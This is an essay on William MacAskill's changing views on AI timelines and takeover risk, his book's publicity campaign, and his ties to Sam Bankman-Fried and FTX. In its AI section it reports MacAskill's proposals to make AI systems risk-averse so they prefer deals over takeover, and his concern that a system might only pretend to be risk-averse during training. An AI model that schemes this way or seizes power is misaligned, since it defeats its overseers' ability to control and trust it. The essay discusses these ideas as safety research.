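All these estimates predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Kokotajlo and Lifland went on to work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is at least as high as the chance MacAskill seemed to give, in his endnote, of transformative AI arriving by the end of the century.

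Lifland's side has changed its view a lot too. In 2022, the Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of AGI within twenty years at only 32 per cent. The new update is still a forecast, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. But AI that can do research would end the shortage of researchers that was expected to cause stagnation.

MacAskill now works on this problem full-time as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. In a 2025 interview, he asked listeners to imagine a century of technological change packed into a decade, and said it might actually be many centuries' worth. Institutions would struggle to keep up. He cited Robert Kennedy's remark that the American government would probably have taken much bigger risks in the Cuban Missile Crisis if it had had one day to handle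 it rather than thirteen.

MacAskill's estimate of the risk of AI takeover has changed far less than his view of timing. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments must halt its development. MacAskill said the book's arguments disappointed him, although he considered the risk of takeover "enormously important". A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares took this to mean that he was broadly content with how things were going.

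MacAskill, who posts as wdmacaskill, replied that "the current situation is f-ing crazy" and that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. He put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He favoured pursuing many technical and political measures at once rather than relying only on a global ban, and feared that people who thought a ban was the only hope would give up. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, though he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger jump.

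He was still unsure whether faster AI development would be good, but he leaned towards thinking that speeding up now was mildly good. His new reasons were that a shortage of computing power would slow the later, more dangerous stages, and that society would recognise the problem earlier. He no longer cited preventing stagnation as a reason.

### Beyond takeover

Lock-in remains central to MacAskill's thinking. Commenting on his Better Futures essays, he put existential risk this century at a little under 20 per cent, counting both extinction and lock-in to a future with almost no value. He also argues that a civilisation that survives will, on average, achieve 10 per cent or less of what it could. At 10 per cent, and with an 80 per cent chance of survival, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing every existential risk would raise that to 10 per cent,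 whereas making sure any surviving civilisation flourishes would raise it to 80 per cent.

He held a similar view in 2022, when he wrote in the endnote that the expected value of civilisation's survival was less than 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Ord thought humanity had about an even chance of coming close to the best future if it avoided a major catastrophe. This difference helps explain why MacAskill gave so much of the book to values. But more room for improvement doesn't make improvement easier, and he concedes that it is still unclear how much anyone can do. He and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed whether donors should pay for AI labour to work on such problems during the coming surge in progress in Forethought's October podcast episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

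In his February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill worried that a handful of people at AI companies decide how their systems behave. He expects AI eventually to do nearly all the world's work, so these people are in effect choosing the personality of the whole workforce. A perfectly obedient system might be less likely to seize power for itself, but it would help a person who wanted to. As one option, he suggested that companies make their internal systems follow instructions, strictly monitor the staff who use them, and give the public versions some concern for society.

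He also proposed making AI systems averse to risk, so that they would rather strike a deal than attempt a takeover. A system with a 50 per cent chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars would accept no less than $500 trillion to leave people in charge if it valued every dollar equally. If extra money mattered less to it the more it had, as with most people, a far smaller guaranteed payment could be enough. Companies could also pay systems to reveal that they are misaligned.

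MacAskill suggested training a system to prefer a guaranteed $100 to an even chance of $210 or nothing. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, notes in his summary that this small preference has surprisingly large consequences, according to a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. A system that made this choice however rich it was would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, no matter how large the prize.

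For this to work, the system has to believe that people will pay. It can't easily sue them, and it may suspect that the offer is a test. MacAskill proposed a dedicated institution, run by well-known people, to honour such deals. A harder problem is that a system might only pretend to be risk-averse during training while pursuing other goals. MacAskill acknowledged that this kind of scheming "cuts across everything", but he took some comfort from tests in which chatbots already seemed risk-averse, probably because they had learned from human writing.

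## The publicity campaign before and after the collapse of FTX

Within a month of the American launch, people were arguing about the publicity as well as the book. Supporters saw ordinary book promotion, done unusually well, for a little-known idea. Scott Alexander opened his *Book Review* by recalling that an academic had once told him a book is really an excuse for a public relations campaign. By that standard, Alexander wrote, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. He thought the campaign had succeeded because a rich and well-organised movement had decided to make longtermism famous. Alexander had helped by ordering a copy in March, when the movement's leaders asked everyone to.

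Émile Torres wrote about the same campaign in Salon on 10 September and told readers to beware. Torres argued that longtermists had first courted governments and billionaires and were now selling their ideas to everyone else, through articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, TIME and the BBC. Torres didn't specify which Guardian article, and both Burkeman's review and Anthony's interview had appeared by then.

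Much of Torres's evidence came from the movement's own writing about its image. Early members had voted for the name "effective altruism" over alternatives such as "Big Visions Network". 80,000 Hours had at first promoted "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate more, partly because the idea was simple and controversial enough to attract journalists. MacAskill later thought promoting it so prominently might have been a mistake. The Centre for Effective Altruism had also compiled a long guide to dealing with the press.

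But plenty of charities do the same, and the advice Torres quotes from the guide, to be gracious about people who disagree and not to oversell, is mild. The complaint about the omission of digital people is more serious. According to Torres, MacAskill mentions digital minds in the book only as extra workers and researchers who could keep technology advancing. In the Reddit reply where he blamed a lack of space, MacAskill also linked to a paper on digital minds that Bostrom co-wrote, which suggests he wasn't hiding the subject.

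MacAskill used five pages for rows of human figures, 954 by Alexander's count, to show how many people might live in the future, so he could have made room for digital people if he had considered them a priority. But he was writing for readers who already found longtermism hard to believe, and digital people would have made them harder to persuade. That may be close to what Torres suspected, but choosing an easier argument for beginners isn't deceiving them.

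### The $10 million claim

One article by Torres put the campaign's promotional budget at roughly $10 million. Another said, more carefully, that MacAskill had hired several PR firms, one of them for $12,000 a month, and that his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to money from Dustin Moskovitz. By September 2026, Torres was writing in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that MacAskill's "billionaire buddies" had given him "literally $10 million". Torres's source was a whistleblower at one of the PR firms, who had also gone to the Washington Post. She said that nobody there had ever heard of such a high ceiling, and that it seemed hypocritical in a man who claimed to live modestly.

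Even if the whistleblower is right about the $10 million ceiling, it doesn't show what the campaign cost, because the team may have spent less. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the figure. One calculated that, at $12,000 a month per firm, it would take nearly 140 PR firms working for six months to spend $10 million. Fees are only part of a campaign's cost, but five firms at that rate would charge $720,000 for a year. Another member pointed out that the publisher might have paid for some of the promotion, whereas Torres implied that the money came from effective altruists. This evidence doesn't establish what the campaign cost or who paid for how much of it.

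The charge of hypocrisy is weak, because a book's publicity budget isn't its author's income. MacAskill could have had a huge budget and still given away most of what he earned. Torres has a slightly better case with the launch party, which MacAskill held at a vegan restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438 a head. But for a movement that compares the good each dollar can do, what else the publicity money could have bought matters more. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill used for mosquito nets, $10 million would save about 2,500 lives. One forum member, who thought the book was confused about AI risk, still considered heavy marketing reasonable for an author who believed in it. Another found it strange to spend so much on this book when they thought Ord's *The Precipice* was better.

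### Bankman-Fried before the collapse

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in FTX, described the meeting in a profile it later removed from its website. A reader quoted it in a comment under *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill's first response to the collapse. MacAskill argued that the best way to do good is often to make as much money as possible and give it away. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yep. That makes sense." He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then moved back to California, where MacAskill had offered him a post at the Centre for Effective Altruism. At about the same time, he started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been running the Centre.

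Early in 2018 Alameda was losing money, and a group of colleagues offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. He refused, and they left. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), his fullest account of what he knew, MacAskill writes that he heard about the quarrel afterwards from people who described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. TIME reported that former colleagues had also accused Bankman-Fried of lying to investors, and that MacAskill had heard ethical complaints directly. The difference is important because dishonesty, unlike recklessness, is a reason to refuse someone's donations as well as to avoid investing with them. One of the colleagues who left wrote on the forum that an undisclosed loss of $4 million was not on the agenda for their resignation meeting, but that the dispute hadn't felt "benign" either.

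MacAskill says he stopped worrying because events seemed to have proved the critics wrong. They had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX became enormously successful. Some of them went on to advise the Future Fund, accept its grants or keep much of their wealth on FTX. Several people who had left, or had cut their investment, told MacAskill that his account was accurate. A commenter objected that the critics' later ties to FTX proved nothing about Bankman-Fried's character, since anyone who stayed on good terms with FTX stayed close to its money. This objection is strong for people who took grants, but weaker for those who kept savings on FTX and stood to lose them.

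It was public knowledge in August 2022 that MacAskill advised the Future Fund and admired its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried. The movement was spending freely by then. According to Torres, Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre, had bought an estate in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. Torres quotes the New Yorker's summary of the reasoning, which was that the purchase could pay for itself if it helped to attract "the next Sam Bankman-Fried".

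In March, MacAskill had sent Elon Musk a message offering to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner in buying Twitter. The message became public only at the end of September, in the court case over Musk's purchase. One forum member, who understood that Bankman-Fried might have put in up to $15 billion, asked why nobody had consulted the movement. MacAskill answered in *Personal reflections on FTX* that Bankman-Fried considered Twitter a good investment, which would give him more to donate, and thought blockchain technology could help moderate posts. MacAskill had no strong view on either point and only wanted the two men to talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had promised to give away at least half his wealth, which at the time would have meant more than $100 billion.

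Nobody had exposed the fraud by August, although some people had doubts about FTX. One forum member put the yearly risk of customers losing money at 10 per cent in November 2021 and lowered it to 5 per cent the following March, but he was thinking of hackers and bad investments. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.3 per cent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. In August, the month of the Observer interview, another forum member asked a crypto trader about Bankman-Fried, and the trader said there was barely any divide between FTX and Alameda. The trader still kept using FTX and lost most of his savings.

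### The collapse and MacAskill's response

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than twelve weeks after the Observer interview. Its leaders had used customers' deposits to prop up Alameda, and over a million people lost money. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence.

That evening MacAskill posted the Twitter thread that became *A personal statement on FTX*. He had already resigned from his unpaid role at the Future Fund in a short email. He wrote that FTX had more likely than not misused its customers' money, and that if so, he didn't know whether he felt more rage at Bankman-Fried or more "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* where he had rejected the view that the ends justify the means. He also wrote that he "was probably wrong" to have thought people were unlikely to misuse effective altruist ideas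 in harmful ways.

MacAskill then said little about FTX for over a year. His lawyer advised him not to speak, as did Mintz, the law firm that Effective Ventures had hired to investigate, which feared that he would influence other witnesses. In a 2023 forum comment in *William MacAskill's Shortform*, he wrote that he had not known about the misuse of customer funds. He planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK and to distance himself from being "the face of" the movement, a role that had already made him uneasy on launch day. Some forum members thought his silence was sensible, while others thought it made the movement look guilty.

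In spring 2024 MacAskill published his long post and discussed FTX on two podcasts, Sam Harris's and Clearer Thinking. He wrote that he was horrified to have been Bankman-Fried's entry point into effective altruism. He blamed a halo effect. Before he joined the Future Fund, he had asked a successful crypto investor about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill now assumes that effective altruists are about as likely to commit crimes as other people of similar backgrounds, and he pays more attention to how a company is governed than to whether its leaders seem good. FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer, and an adviser could have asked about those without suspecting fraud.

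Torres makes the harsher accusation that MacAskill and others deliberately lied about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. MacAskill had said publicly that Bankman-Fried planned to give away 99 per cent of his wealth, and had praised him for being a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was flying on private jets and living in a penthouse worth at least $30 million. MacAskill replies that he believed what he said. Ten people shared the penthouse, so Bankman-Fried's share came to about $3 million, which a man worth $20 billion could spend and still give away 99 per cent. But MacAskill had visited the building, which he calls "extremely high-end", and people who heard him talk about the Corolla would not have guessed that. He gave a misleading picture, though Torres doesn't show that he did so deliberately.

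### What the fraud counts against

Some critics blame effective altruist ideas. Torres argues that earning to give already excuses working for "immoral organizations" if enough of the money goes to charity. A commenter on MacAskill's 2024 post thought effective altruist reasoning had helped motivate the fraud. He calculated that effective altruists had committed over 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history, while making up about a millionth of the world's population. But if FTX alone makes up more than 10 per cent of the list, the list has fewer than ten entries. Almost any small group would look terrible in a comparison chosen after one of its members had committed an enormous crime.

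A better argument concerns risk. Most people avoid bets that could ruin them, but a donor who wants to do as much good as possible may value every dollar equally, because there is always more good to buy. Suppose this donor can bet everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling the money. The expected gain is 2 per cent, so the donor accepts, and by the same reasoning accepts again. After ten bets the expected fortune is 22 per cent larger, but the chance of having anything left is 1 in 840.

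This could explain the doubling down that Bankman-Fried's colleagues complained about in 2018. It doesn't explain taking customers' deposits, which requires the further belief that the good a person will do outweighs the wrong. MacAskill rejects that belief in *Personal reflections on FTX*, arguing that even utilitarians have strong reasons to act with integrity, and that nobody should be confident enough in utilitarianism to override common-sense moral rules. He regrets treating this as an afterthought when he explained effective altruism to the public. The danger was foreseeable. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, had already warned that thinking in terms of existential risk could end up "justifying almost anything that increases our odds of surviving". Torres quoted the passage two months before the collapse.

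Defenders of the movement blame Bankman-Fried alone. As a defence of longtermism, this is largely right, because his crimes don't change how much future people matter or how many of them there could be. But longtermists also ask the public to trust their judgement about remote and unfamiliar risks, and they missed a serious risk in one of their own largest donors. Professional investors missed it too, which makes the failure more forgivable, but it is still relevant to whether the public should trust longtermists' judgement.

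The criticism about rich donors doesn't depend on any view about philosophy. Dozens of projects had planned around FTX money that they then couldn't use. One forum commenter thought people had found it hard to raise concerns because so many salaries depended on the same source. The money was also hard to replace. In a later post on the same forum page, MacAskill wrote that almost none of his many conversations with wealthy people about giving had led anywhere, and that the movement was "incredibly lucky" to have found Moskovitz and Tuna early.

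### The Sunday Times interview of November 2026

By 2026 the effective altruism movement was expecting another fortune, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link to it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). On 29 November, after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market flotation, the Sunday Times published an interview with MacAskill by Madeline Spence.

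The blogger nescio13 (2026) described the interview as celebratory in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*. By nescio13's account, Spence treated the flotation as a big win for effective altruism, and MacAskill spoke of "a huge unlock of charitable money" arriving in stages over the next year. nescio13 opposes longtermism but not effective altruism, and was happy that friends in the movement could feel vindicated after the Bankman-Fried scandal. But nescio13 complained that Spence never asked how far effective altruism is also responsible for pushing humanity towards extinction, and wrote that, if it is, next year's donations may be like winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

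The friendly tone and the new money resemble those of August 2022, but this time other coverage was much more hostile. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) had accused the Silicon Valley elite of embracing the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. eNCA reported accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

Spence did not ask MacAskill whether Anthropic had safeguards that would still work if its leaders turned out to be less good than they seemed. That question was also easier to ask than one about Bankman-Fried's money in 2022, because pressing MacAskill then could not have uncovered a fraud that, by his account, he knew nothing about. By November 2026 the public was debating the dangers of advanced AI, and MacAskill worked on them full-time. He had even written, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, that AI companies were particularly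 on his mind when he warned against relying on "good people" to run a company well.
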